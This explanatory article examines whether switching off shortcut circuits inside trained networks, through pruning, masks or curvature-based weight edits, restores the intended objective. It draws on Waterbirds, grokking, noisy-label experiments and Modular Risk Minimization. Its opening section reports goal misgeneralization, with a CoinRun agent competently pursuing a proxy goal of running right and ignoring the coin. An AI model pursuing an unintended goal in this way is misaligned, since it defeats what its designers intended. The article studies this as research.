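# Can removing shortcut circuits make a model generalize its intended objective out of distribution?

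## What does it mean to remove a shortcut circuit?

Shortcut removal is a proposed way to repair a trained neural network that gives right answers for the wrong reason. For example, a network trained to recognize cows in photographs may learn to respond to grass, because most photographed cows stand on it, and then fail to recognize a cow on a beach. The usual repair is to retrain the network on better data. In shortcut removal, researchers instead look for the internal parts that respond to grass and switch them off, hoping that the remaining parts respond to the cow. The idea draws on mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. It has attracted interest in AI safety because agents trained to reach a goal can also learn shortcuts.

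### An agent that runs past the coin

CoinRun is a simple platform video game. A character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which ends the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on the game by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network toward actions that earn reward. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. A program generated levels varied enough that the agent could not succeed by memorizing moves, but in every training level the coin sat at the far right, next to a wall. After training, the researchers put the coin in random reachable places, and the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

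The agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies as well as before, but it went to the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues therefore counted two kinds of failure separately. They counted a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck, and goal misgeneralization when it missed the coin but reached the far end. Goal misgeneralization means that a model that did well in training competently pursues an unintended goal under new conditions.

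They also quantified the distinction. For any path an agent takes, one can compute how probable that path is under a goal-directed agent and under an unoptimized policy. Goal misgeneralization then means that the agent gets low reward and its path is better explained by a goal. In a small grid world, a path that led reliably to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. The probability was 0.067 for a policy that got stuck when its starting point changed.

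Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, added the requirement that the model still be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. They provisionally take this to mean that a little tuning would be enough for it to do so. Their definition concerns only behaviour, so a model can meet it without representing a goal internally. An agent's running to the right therefore does not show that it has a removable "run right" component.

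Which rule the CoinRun agent had learned isn't obvious, because running right and running to the wall look the same in an ordinary level. To distinguish them, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and the agent passed through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the critic, a part of the training system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, which means that two parts of one system had learned different substitutes for the coin. The coin still had a small influence on the agent, which missed it somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see the coin would have. Someone who wants to remove the shortcut would hope to strengthen this kind of influence.

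### Terms for the fault and for the repair

The Waterbirds dataset illustrates most of the terms. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced this dataset, which combines photographs of birds with separate photographs of backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The intended objective is the rule the designers want the network to follow, which here is to classify each picture by the bird. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in training but fails when conditions change. The background is a shortcut here because most of the waterbirds in the training pictures appear over water. A distribution shift is a change between the training data and the data a model is later used on, such as new pictures in which half the waterbirds stand on land. Researchers call the later data out-of-distribution.

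Conflicting examples are training images in which the shortcut points to the wrong answer. Waterbirds has few of them, with only 56 of its 4,795 training images showing a waterbird on land. Average accuracy hides how a model does on such cases, so Sagawa and colleagues split the data into four groups, one for each pairing of bird and background, and reported worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the groups. A network with standard training classified every training image correctly, but its test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in its worst group.

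Reweighting gives some training examples more influence on the loss, the error measure that training reduces. For instance, one could count each of the 56 waterbirds on land fifty times. *Shortcut Invariance* (Pal and Varshney, 2025) describes reweighting as the approach of most earlier work on shortcuts. Reweighting needs either labels that mark the shortcut or a way to guess where the shortcut fails, such as looking for examples with high loss.

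Removal works on the network's parts, and its vocabulary comes from interpretability. In a survey of that field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a circuit as a portion of a network's computational graph: a set of components, and the connections that carry information between them, which jointly contribute to some behaviour. Their standard example is the induction circuit, a pair of attention heads that together let a language model pick up a pattern from its input. (An attention head is a component that moves information from one word's position to another's.)

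A subnetwork is what remains of a network when some of its parts are switched off. *The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen, 2024) studied subnetworks of BERT, an older language model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One of these subnetworks might keep half of the attention heads and larger layers. A mask is the list of ones and zeros that records which parts are kept, so 1, 0, 1 over three heads keeps the first and third. Ablation means switching off a component to see or change what the model does. *The Heuristic Core* ablated a head by replacing its output with its average over the training data. Pruning removes components permanently, for example by deleting the heads marked 0 from the saved model.

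A circuit is the part of a model that does a particular job, and a subnetwork is the part left active when a mask switches off the rest. Removing a shortcut circuit means finding a mask that switches off that circuit and leaves a subnetwork that follows the intended objective.

### Why held-out accuracy does not reveal the rule

Developers normally check a model on held-out data, a random portion of the dataset that they keep out of training. This catches a model that has merely memorized its examples, but not one that has learned a shortcut.

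*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) illustrates the point with pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules can tell them apart, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three rules also work on held-out pictures with the same regularities. A plain network learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer predicted shape.

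More generally, let *f* be the intended rule, *g* the shortcut, and *P* the distribution that supplies both the training and the held-out data. If *f* and *g* agree on every input that *P* can produce, they get the same score on any sample from *P*, however large. If they disagree on a fraction α of inputs, their accuracies differ by at most α. A classifier that got every waterbird on land wrong and everything else right would score about 98.8% on data with the same mix of birds and backgrounds as the Waterbirds training set.

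*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for agents. It calls a level distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal (running right) falls more than *C* short of the best possible return on the true goal (the coin). Suppose such levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment, returns lie between 0 and 1, and any policy within ε of the best average training return counts as acceptable. If α is no larger than ε, then at least one acceptable policy pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls more than β*C* short on the true goal. The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not whether training will find it. In CoinRun α was zero, so further optimization on the same levels could not have ruled the policy out.

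Chance can determine which of the acceptable rules a network learns. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found that training runs differing only in their seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the initial weights, can produce models with equal held-out accuracy but different shortcuts. They distinguish this from a worse case, in which the shortcut raises held-out accuracy. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks may reflect knowledge absent from the image, so a classifier that ignored them could score lower on held-out pictures but still be the better choice for unmarked skin.

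The problem persists in recent models. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small transformers that differed only in random seed, then taught each one a geometry task about cities. Each training question used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world, and the out-of-distribution questions mixed the two. Median accuracy was 0.89 on held-out questions like those in training. On the mixed questions, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50 across models, and the models that never generalized had fitted the unmixed questions as well as those that did.

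Other measurements from training can help predict failures when a shortcut is absent. Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, marked images of handwritten digits with a coloured pixel that gave away the answer. A simple predictor used such measurements from recent steps, including loss, confidence and the size of weight changes, to forecast whether a lasting gap between accuracy with and without the pixel would open in the next 200 steps. It was right 74% of the time on new runs, where guessing would give 50%, but only 58% of the time on a different architecture. Building the predictor also required earlier runs in which Monin had already observed failures on images without the pixel. A forecast of failure also does not identify the parts of the network responsible, which is necessary for removing them.

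### The proposal and its four conditions

Removing a shortcut circuit could help if the network has also learned the intended rule. Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) reported in *Can Subnetwork Structure Be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?* that networks that rely on a misleading cue still contain subnetworks that do not. If this is true in general, repairing the network requires little or no new learning.

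Suppose a simplified bird classifier adds two numbers, *u* from the bird and *v* from the background, and answers "waterbird" when the sum is positive. In most training images *u* and *v* have the same sign, so their relative size doesn't affect the answer. When a waterbird is on land, *v* is negative, and the answer is wrong if *v* is larger in magnitude than *u*. Removing the shortcut circuit means switching off the parts that compute *v*, so that *u* alone determines the answer. In CoinRun, the same operation would switch off whatever makes the agent move right and keep whatever makes it move toward the coin.

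Real networks need not divide so neatly. For removal to work, four things have to be true:

1. The network learned the intended mechanism.
2. Researchers can identify the shortcut with the data they have.
3. The intended mechanism works without the removed parts.
4. The result holds across seeds and across kinds of distribution shift.

A model may lack the intended mechanism because a shortcut that already gives right answers leaves little error for training to correct. In *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026), every model trained with a strong correlation between shortcut and label formed a shortcut circuit early on. A second circuit, which computed the intended rule, matured and displaced the first only in the models that went on to generalize. Ablating the shortcut in a model that didn't generalize might not uncover a working circuit for the intended rule.

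Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, found a related loss in image classifiers. They took some layers from a network trained on images with shortcuts, trained the remaining layers on clean images, and measured how much more error the resulting network had than one trained only on clean images. The extra error reflects useful features that the shortcut-trained layers failed to preserve, and most of it came from the deeper layers. Masking cannot restore these features because the network no longer computes them.

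Identifying the shortcut is hard for the same reason that held-out accuracy is uninformative. If the coin is at the right end of every available level, recordings of the network's activity on those levels can't show whether it is responding to the coin or to the right end. A person has to supply examples where the two cues conflict, or judge which cue is wrong. But conflicting examples are also good training data. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably. The argument for removal is therefore strongest where such examples are very scarce or retraining is expensive. The shortcut may also be spread across the network. When Tsoy and Konstantinov divided each of their networks into six blocks, no single block accounted for the whole shortcut.

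Even when a shortcut is correctly identified, the intended mechanism may depend on it. In the simplified picture, *u* would then take part of its input from the components that compute *v*. Bhaskar and colleagues found this arrangement in BERT, where heads that detect simple features such as repeated words also feed the heads that handle harder sentences. Ablating the simple heads made the model worse on the sentences where word overlap is misleading. A shortcut could also survive the removal of its circuit, because other components can compensate for a disabled one. Barez and colleagues give this "hydra effect" as one reason why locating a mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour.

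Success with one seed and one kind of shift is weak evidence of success with others. In the stars and moons example, a network that loses its position rule may fall back on counting white pixels, which passes a test with moved shapes but fails one with resized shapes. Benchmarks for other remedies already show similar fragility. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), a training method called PDE had slightly better worst-group accuracy than its rivals on the original data, but that accuracy dropped by about 34.7% when the make-up of the minority group changed. A pruned bird classifier that does well on the usual waterbirds over land could fail in the same way on species that were rare in that group.

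## Do networks hold separate memorizing and generalizing mechanisms?

Shortcut removal assumes that one network can hold two separable mechanisms for the same task. The best evidence for this comes from networks that memorize. A memorizing mechanism stores answers to particular training examples, while a generalizing mechanism computes answers using a rule that holds beyond those examples. Much of this research uses small arithmetic tasks because researchers know the exact rule and can check whether a network computes it.

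### Grokking

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 20 is 7. The full table has 12,769 sums, and a network sees some of them in training and has to fill in the rest. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained networks on small algorithmic tasks like this one and found that a network could fit its training examples while doing no better than chance on the others, then get those right too much later in training. This delayed generalization, known as grokking, is puzzling because training seems to have nothing left to correct once the network gets every training example right.

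Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 113-hour table. It soon got every training sum right, but needed about 10,000 passes through the data before it got nearly all the others right. By then it was adding numbers by rotation:

1. It turns each number *a* into a point on a circle with coordinates cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). Here *w* = 2π*k*/113, and the whole number *k* is the frequency.
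2. It combines the points for *a* and *b*, using the standard trigonometric identities, to get the cosine and sine of *w*(*a* + *b*).
3. For each possible answer *c*, it computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer.
4. It adds up these scores over several frequencies. With one frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one, but they score badly at other frequencies.

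The network relied on just five frequencies, so the researchers could remove either the rotation mechanism or everything else. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing the others improved it slightly.

Nanda and colleagues then applied both ablations throughout training and found three phases. The network first memorized the training sums. Next, the rotation mechanism grew while accuracy on unseen sums stayed low. Finally, weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, removed the memorizing components. Accuracy on unseen sums jumped only in this last phase. For a while, the network contained a rule for addition, but its memorized answers kept the rule from showing in the output. Someone hoping to repair a network by removing circuits would want to find it in this state.

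The two mechanisms are sometimes harder to separate. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) ran the same test on modular subtraction. Keeping only the key frequencies raised the loss from about 0.0000001 to 0.71, whereas on addition the same step halved an already tiny loss. The subtraction network also depended on several frequencies that did not look important enough to count as key.

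### Competition inside the network

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, looked for the two mechanisms among the neurons of a network trained on sparse parity. In this task, the input is a list of 40 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the numbers at three fixed positions. The network had to learn which three positions matter from 1,000 examples. It had 1,000 hidden neurons, far more than the task requires.

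To find the neurons that mattered, Merrill and colleagues ranked them by the size of their incoming weights, pruned from the bottom, and kept the smallest set that still reproduced all of the full network's predictions. This set was large early in training, but when the network began to generalize, the set shrank to six neurons in three runs and eight in the other two. A network can compute the product of three two-valued inputs with eight neurons, one for each combination of inputs, and the researchers also constructed a version that needs only six.

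The few neurons that came to dominate the network's predictions had weights of ordinary size until shortly before the transition, when their weights grew quickly and those of the other neurons shrank. After the transition, the other neurons alone matched the full network's predictions less often. Merrill and colleagues interpret this as competition between a dense subnetwork that generalizes poorly and a sparse one that replaces it.

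In a separate experiment, they also trained transformers on modular addition and division. Before grokking, accuracy was near zero on unseen divisions but above chance on unseen additions. The accuracy on additions matched the share of sums that a network could answer by swapping the two numbers and looking up the result, for example answering 5 + 3 because 3 + 5 was in the training set. The early mechanism therefore probably included this small rule as well as stored answers, in which case "memorizing" does not fully describe it.

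### Why weight decay favours one mechanism

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain why the generalizing mechanism wins. With weight decay, training minimizes

*L* = *L*<sub>answers</sub> + (*α*/2)‖*θ*‖²

where *L*<sub>answers</sub> measures error on the training answers, ‖*θ*‖ is the parameter norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. Even when every answer is right, a network can lower the first term by becoming more confident, which means giving the right answer a higher score, or logit. Larger logits usually require larger weights, and these raise the second term.

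A mechanism is efficient if it produces large logits with a small parameter norm. Suppose that a memorizing mechanism needs a norm of 20 to reach some level of confidence and a generalizing mechanism needs 10. The penalty on the squared norm is then four times as large for the memorizing mechanism (400 versus 100). Training can keep lowering the total loss by strengthening the generalizing mechanism and weakening the memorizing one. In grokking, generalization is delayed because the memorizing mechanism, though less efficient, is quicker to learn. In a toy simulation, Varma and colleagues made the generalizing mechanism the less efficient one, and the test loss never fell. When they made both equally quick to learn, the delay disappeared.

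A memorizing mechanism should become less efficient as the training set grows, because it has to store something more for each new example, while a rule that already covers the example needs no change. To check this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, which a network can only memorize, and others on enough data that the rotation mechanism produced over 95% of their output. As the training set grew, the memorizing networks needed more parameter norm to produce a given logit, but the generalizing networks did not.

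There should therefore be a critical dataset size below which memorizing is more efficient than generalizing, and Varma and colleagues used this to predict a new phenomenon they call ungrokking. They took networks that had learned addition perfectly and continued training them on a small part of the same addition table. Every example agreed with the rule the networks already used, but when the subset was small enough, accuracy on the remaining sums fell from near-perfect to near zero. As they had also predicted, the drop was sharp and came at the same subset size regardless of the strength of weight decay. Later training can thus displace a generalizing mechanism even if no example contradicts it, which is a risk for any repair followed by fine-tuning on a small dataset.

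Near the critical size, the two mechanisms can be about equally strong. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks in this region, and at least six settled at middling accuracy. The networks varied a lot with the random seed, which affected how efficient each mechanism was.

This theory doesn't fully explain grokking, which can occur without weight decay, although more slowly. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has an effect similar to that of weight decay. They also expect sharp transitions only when a task has two distinct groups of solutions with nothing in between, and language tasks probably have many mechanisms of varying speed and efficiency. In *Omnigrok*, however, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking outside arithmetic, on image, language and molecule tasks.

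A network with the capacity to memorize does not always memorize before it generalizes, because learning speed also matters. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) compared how long transformers of different sizes took to learn modular division with how long they took to memorize a table of random answers of the same size. Small models learned the rule sooner than they could have memorized the table, so they generalized without delay, even when they had room to store all the answers. Larger models memorized faster, and consistent grokking began near the size at which memorizing the table became faster than learning the rule.

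### Splitting a network trained on wrong answers

Once a network has grokked, little of the memorizing mechanism is left to study. Researchers can keep both mechanisms in place by giving some training examples random wrong labels. No rule predicts these labels, so the network can fit them only by memorizing.

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, trained a two-layer network on half of the modular addition table, with 35% of the training answers wrong. Without regularization, the network reached nearly 100% accuracy on unseen sums and still reproduced the wrong answers from its training data.

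To tell the neurons apart, they used the fact that the rule requires periodic weights. They took the Fourier transform of each neuron's weights, which splits them into frequencies with amplitudes *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*p*</sub>, and computed the inverse participation ratio:

IPR = Σ*x*<sub>*i*</sub>⁴ / (Σ*x*<sub>*i*</sub>²)²

This measure is 1 when a single component holds all the weight and 1/*p* when all *p* components are equal. Neurons in the trained network fell into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. Pruning the lowest-scoring neurons first reduced accuracy on the wrong labels but left accuracy on unseen sums high. Pruning the highest-scoring neurons first did the reverse. Testing both directions matters because pruning in one direction alone might only show that wrong labels are easier to disrupt.

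Ordinary regularization had much the same effect as pruning. With weight decay or dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training), nearly all the neurons became periodic. Batch normalization, which rescales neurons' outputs, weakened the memorizing neurons but didn't remove them. With enough regularization, the network gave the correct sum even for mislabelled training examples. Pruning may therefore be unnecessary for anyone who can still retrain a model of this kind.

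*Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* (Liu and Lu, 2026) tested the split under harsher conditions, with the more common ReLU activation, widths of up to 4,097 neurons, and up to 80% wrong labels. Besides IPR, it scored neurons by strength, the largest contribution a neuron could make to the output. Strength requires no knowledge of the task, and it also worked on modular multiplication, where IPR helped little.

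Their procedure ranks the neurons by score and adds them one at a time from the top. The generalizing part is the group of neurons that has the highest accuracy on correctly labelled validation sums. The procedure then adds neurons from the bottom until they reproduce the wrong labels to a chosen level of accuracy, and these neurons are the memorizing part. In wide enough networks, the two parts shared no neurons.

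Even so, keeping only the generalizing part improved accuracy on unseen sums by a limited amount, mostly when there were few wrong labels. Liu and Lu improved it far more by filtering within each neuron, keeping the strongest frequency in its weights and deleting the rest. With 80% of the training labels wrong, the filtered network was almost perfect on unseen sums, while the deleted frequencies on their own still reproduced many of the wrong labels. A similar filter on a transformer, which kept 20 frequencies in its output layer, had more modest effects. It raised accuracy on unseen sums from 76.8% to 87.8%, and lowered accuracy on the wrong labels from 100% to 36.8% and on correctly labelled training sums from 100% to 98.1%.

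Filtering only the selected neurons worked less well than filtering the whole network, so the discarded neurons must also have carried part of the rule. A single neuron can take part in both mechanisms, so dividing the neurons into disjoint sets does not necessarily separate the mechanisms. Frequency filtering avoids this problem, but only because Liu and Lu knew in advance that the solution was periodic. Nobody has a comparable description of what a network should compute to recognize a bird.

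### Finding memorization from curvature

Another approach is to look for weights that few examples depend on. Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in some direction. For a single memorized example, the curvature is very high in some directions, because a small change to the weights that store the answer ruins it. Most other examples don't use those weights, so when researchers average the curvature over a large dataset, directions that serve one example look nearly flat, while directions that serve many stay curved. Researchers can estimate this average with the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a model's output is to each direction in its weights.

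Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used this idea to edit a model's weights. They ran sample data through the model and recorded the inputs to a weight matrix and the gradients at its output. From these they calculated input directions with strengths *μ*<sub>*j*</sub> and output directions with strengths *λ*<sub>*i*</sub>. Each pairing of an output direction with an input direction is one component of the matrix, with estimated curvature *λ*<sub>*i*</sub>*μ*<sub>*j*</sub>. The edit keeps the components with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of their total curvature, such as 60% or 75%, and sets the rest to zero. This is like a pruning mask, but it removes directions in the weights instead of neurons.

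They tried it on an image classifier trained with 10% random labels. The classifier then reproduced 3.5% of those random labels, down from 81.6%, and gave the true label for 66.5% of the same images, up from 10.5%. Accuracy on held-out images rose from 67.0% to 71.7% without retraining, though a model trained on correct labels reached 77.2%.

On OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter language model with public training data, the edit cut exact recitation of memorized training passages from 99.9% to 3.4%. It also generalized better than a rival method, BalancedSubnet, which learns a mask from examples of text to forget. On famous quotations that neither method had used, the edited model still recited 16.1%, compared with 60.0% for BalancedSubnet. But the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 19.0 to 22.8, and some abilities suffered much more than others:

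| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model reasoned exactly as before until the last step, where it added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Recall of less common facts suffered especially, and accuracy on naming companies' chief executives fell by 78%. Merullo and colleagues can't say whether the model had memorized its arithmetic or whether precise calculation uses directions that few other tasks need. Either way, low curvature identifies what the model rarely uses, which can include abilities worth keeping. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer from the company behind the research, concedes that the edit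 can be heavy-handed. The researchers also needed some known memorized passages to decide which layers to edit, and they warn that memorized text may resurface after further training.

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, examined where this separation holds. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, plus 500 images of pure noise with arbitrary labels. In the first layer, keeping about 45 of the most curved directions preserved nearly all the accuracy on photographs, while accuracy on the noise images fell below 30%. The last layer had no such separation, and accuracy on both rose together as they kept more directions.

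The separation also depended on the data used to measure curvature. When 10% of the photographs had wrong labels, the researchers could separate memorized from general knowledge across the whole network if they measured curvature only on the correctly labelled photographs. If they included the mislabelled ones, they could separate the two only in particular layers. The averaging argument does not fully explain these results. In the first layer, mislabelled photographs contributed to the curved and flat directions in the same proportion as the others, which would be unexpected if memorized examples occupied only the flat directions.

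Bernstein and colleagues' most relevant experiment for repair used a small transformer that learned from examples in its input. Each input listed pairs of *x* and *y* related by a hidden linear rule, and the model had to predict the last *y*. At first the model also did well on rules it hadn't been trained on, but it later memorized the limited set of training rules and got worse on new ones. The researchers then removed the flat directions from one of its feed-forward layers, which transform each position in the input separately. Without retraining, this recovered about half of the performance on new rules that the model had lost since its best point in training, but performance on the memorized rules got worse. The same edit to an attention layer harmed both. A developer who had noticed the decline in time could have done better by keeping the earlier model.

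Bernstein and colleagues also calculated the gain from removal in a simple linear model. The model has *r* useful features and *d* "barcode" features, which are random numbers that identify an example but carry no information about its label. It fits *n* examples, some of them mislabelled. If *σ*² is the total variance of the label noise, deleting the barcode features after training reduces the expected squared error on new data by

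*σ*² · *d* / (*n* − *r* − *d* − 1)

With 10 useful features, 50 barcode features and 161 examples, the reduction is half the noise variance. With 1,061 examples it is only a twentieth of the noise variance, because chance correlations between barcodes and wrong labels average out. The formula assumes that useful features can be distinguished from barcodes. When a useful feature is weak, its direction blends with the barcodes, and deleting flat directions removes it too. If few labels are wrong, this loss can outweigh the gain from removing the barcodes.

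Some memorized content is also worth having. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses a learner whose training labels mostly follow a rule, while the rest are random "facts". The learner has to apply the rule to new inputs and recall the facts. Given enough capacity, one set of weights can do both without being divided into two parts. For many of the simple learners studied, the regularization strength that works best for the rule makes recall worse. Deeper networks trained on a CIFAR-10 version of the task largely avoided this conflict.

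### Why a shortcut is harder to isolate than a memorized answer

All these experiments could use held-out data to detect memorization, but held-out data don't reveal shortcuts. Liu and Lu could choose neurons by checking which ones helped on unseen sums. The same procedure applied to the cow classifier would keep any neuron that responds to grass, because grass also predicts cows in held-out photographs.

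The efficiency argument also works differently for shortcuts than for memorization. Memorizing more data takes more parameter norm, but a rule about grass needs the same norm for a thousand photographs as for a million, provided that the cows are still standing on grass. If that rule needs less norm than recognizing a cow does, weight decay should favour the shortcut. Conflicting examples could reverse this, because a network that relies on the shortcut has to memorize each exception, and with enough exceptions the intended rule needs less norm. This may partly explain why moving the coin in only 2% of CoinRun's levels helped the agent so much, although nobody measured the efficiency of its mechanisms.

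Curvature could be misleading. In Waterbirds, a network that classifies by background uses the same directions for nearly every training image, so those directions should be strongly curved. If it memorizes the 56 waterbirds on land, the directions for those images should be nearly flat. Removing flat directions would then leave the shortcut in place and delete the memorized answers for waterbirds on land, the kind of image on which the network fails.

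## Does a model that relies on a shortcut still contain the intended solution?

The first condition for shortcut removal is that the network has learned the intended mechanism. The best-known evidence that a biased network can learn it comes from experiments by Zhang and colleagues in 2021. The strength of this evidence depends on what data they used to search for subnetworks.

### Modular Risk Minimization

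Zhang and colleagues built on the lottery ticket hypothesis, an older idea about pruning. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024) defines it as the hypothesis that a network contains a subnetwork that, trained alone from the same initial weights, can match the full trained network in no more training steps. Zhang and colleagues' functional lottery ticket hypothesis is that the full network contains a subnetwork that can do better than the full network out of distribution.

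A linear example shows why a smaller network might do better. Suppose a classifier predicts the sign of a weighted sum of 101 inputs, each 1 or −1. One input always matches the right answer and has a weight of 1. The other 100 each match it 90% of the time in training and have weights of 0.1. The classifier is practically always right in training. If the 100 weak inputs later match only half the time, they outweigh the reliable one in about a sixth of cases. Deleting all but nine of them prevents this, because the remaining weak weights add up to only 0.9. Zhang and colleagues derived a more general result: when there are enough misleading inputs, a sparse classifier does about as well as a full one on the training distribution and better outside it.

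Their method for finding such a subnetwork in a deep network, Modular Risk Minimization (MRM), has three steps:

1. Train the full network in the usual way.
2. Learn a mask over its weights.
3. Return the surviving weights to their initial values and retrain them without the others.

The second step uses a technique that Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) developed in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* to look for modules in trained networks. The weights stay frozen, and each one gets a score *l* that sets its probability of being kept, 1/(1 + e<sup>−*l*</sup>). Csordás and colleagues start every probability at 0.9. In each iteration, the program draws random masks that keep some weights and remove others, measures the loss and adjusts the scores to reduce it. A penalty on the scores pushes all the probabilities down, so a weight tends to be kept only if it is necessary for the task.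 At the end, weights with a probability above 0.5 are kept and the rest are removed. The masks contain only ones and zeros because fractions could rescale the weights and change what the network computes.

For this second step, Zhang and colleagues learned the mask on data from the shifted distribution, where the shortcut no longer works, to test whether a biased network contains an unbiased subnetwork. They call a mask an "oracle" when the search uses such extra information about the test conditions. A developer without this information has to learn the mask on the training data. An oracle mask can show that a good subnetwork exists, but it isn't a practical repair, since anyone with labelled data from the new conditions could train the network on that data instead.

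The subnetwork learns its rule when it is retrained in the third step. High accuracy therefore shows that its structure and initial weights are well suited to learning the rule, but not that the original trained network already had the rule.

### Coloured digits

Zhang and colleagues' main test used FullColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each digit tends to have its own colour. The intended objective is to classify by shape, and colour is the shortcut. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SFP*, later compared MRM with standard training on this dataset and on two datasets of objects. The digits had their usual colour with probability 0.8 in one training set and 0.6 in another, and random colours in the test. Test accuracy was as follows:

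| Dataset | Standard training | MRM | Training on unbiased data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FullColoredMNIST | 62.2% | 81.0% | 94.0% |
| ColoredObject | 59.2% | 60.7% | 75.8% |
| SceneObject | 27.4% | 26.7% | 45.5% |

On the digits, MRM closed more than half of the gap between standard training and training on unbiased data, but it made little difference on the objects. Wang and colleagues reported the favourable digit result even though they were promoting a rival pruning method.

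The network with standard training got 62.2% right (first row) on ten digits in random colours. A classifier that used only colour would get about 10% right, so the network must have learned a good deal about shape. Its training accuracy also suggests this. *Exploring Optimal Substructure for Out-of-distribution Generalization via Feature-targeted Model Pruning* (2022), an earlier version of the comparison, reports a training accuracy of 93.96%, whereas colour alone could give little more than 80% even in the more strongly biased training set. The network may have memorized some of the remainder. MRM started from a network that partly followed the intended rule and produced one that followed it more reliably.

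MRM did worse when conflicting examples were scarce. Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning*, tested it on a different version of coloured digits, learning the mask on the training data. When 0.5% of the training images had a conflicting colour, MRM reached 60.98% accuracy on a balanced test set and standard training reached 62.36%. At 5%, both methods reached about 95%. Park and colleagues attribute the failure to the search for the mask. On strongly biased data, the shape weights and the colour weights both help to reduce the loss, so the search is unlikely to delete the colour weights.

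The penalty on the number of weights does not solve this problem. In the linear example, it would favour the reliable input, because that one input can replace many weak ones. But colour is simpler than shape, so a network may need fewer weights to detect it. A search for the smallest subnetwork that fits the training data could then keep the shortcut and delete the intended mechanism.

Park and colleagues found much better subnetworks when they gave conflicting examples more influence on the search, a method they call contrastive weight pruning. Their plots of the network's internal representations show test images grouped largely by colour before pruning and by digit afterwards, although no surviving weight had changed. Returning the surviving weights to their initial values, as MRM does, limited the improvement, and continuing from the trained values worked better. The trained weights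 therefore seem to have held useful information about shape that MRM's third step discards.

### When the shortcut is never wrong

All these training sets had at least a few conflicting examples. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) used training sets with none. In its coloured digits, every 1 was pink, every 5 was orange, and so on, so colour and shape predicted the label equally well. It also used "dominoes", which stacked a handwritten 0 or 1 on top of a picture that was harder to classify, such as a coat or a dress. In training, the top and bottom pictures always agreed on the label. In the test, only the bottom picture determined the label, and the top one was random.

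Networks with standard training scored at or near chance on the test, with 12.3% on the ten coloured digits, 52.9% on the coats and dresses, and 50.0% on a version with cars and trucks. Pagliardini and colleagues then ran MRM on dominoes with a 7 or a 9 at the bottom, and the subnetworks it found did no better than chance. They concluded that the full network had learned to ignore the bottom picture completely and so contained no unbiased subnetwork. In their view, MRM needs a shortcut that sometimes fails, such as one that is right only 90% of the time.

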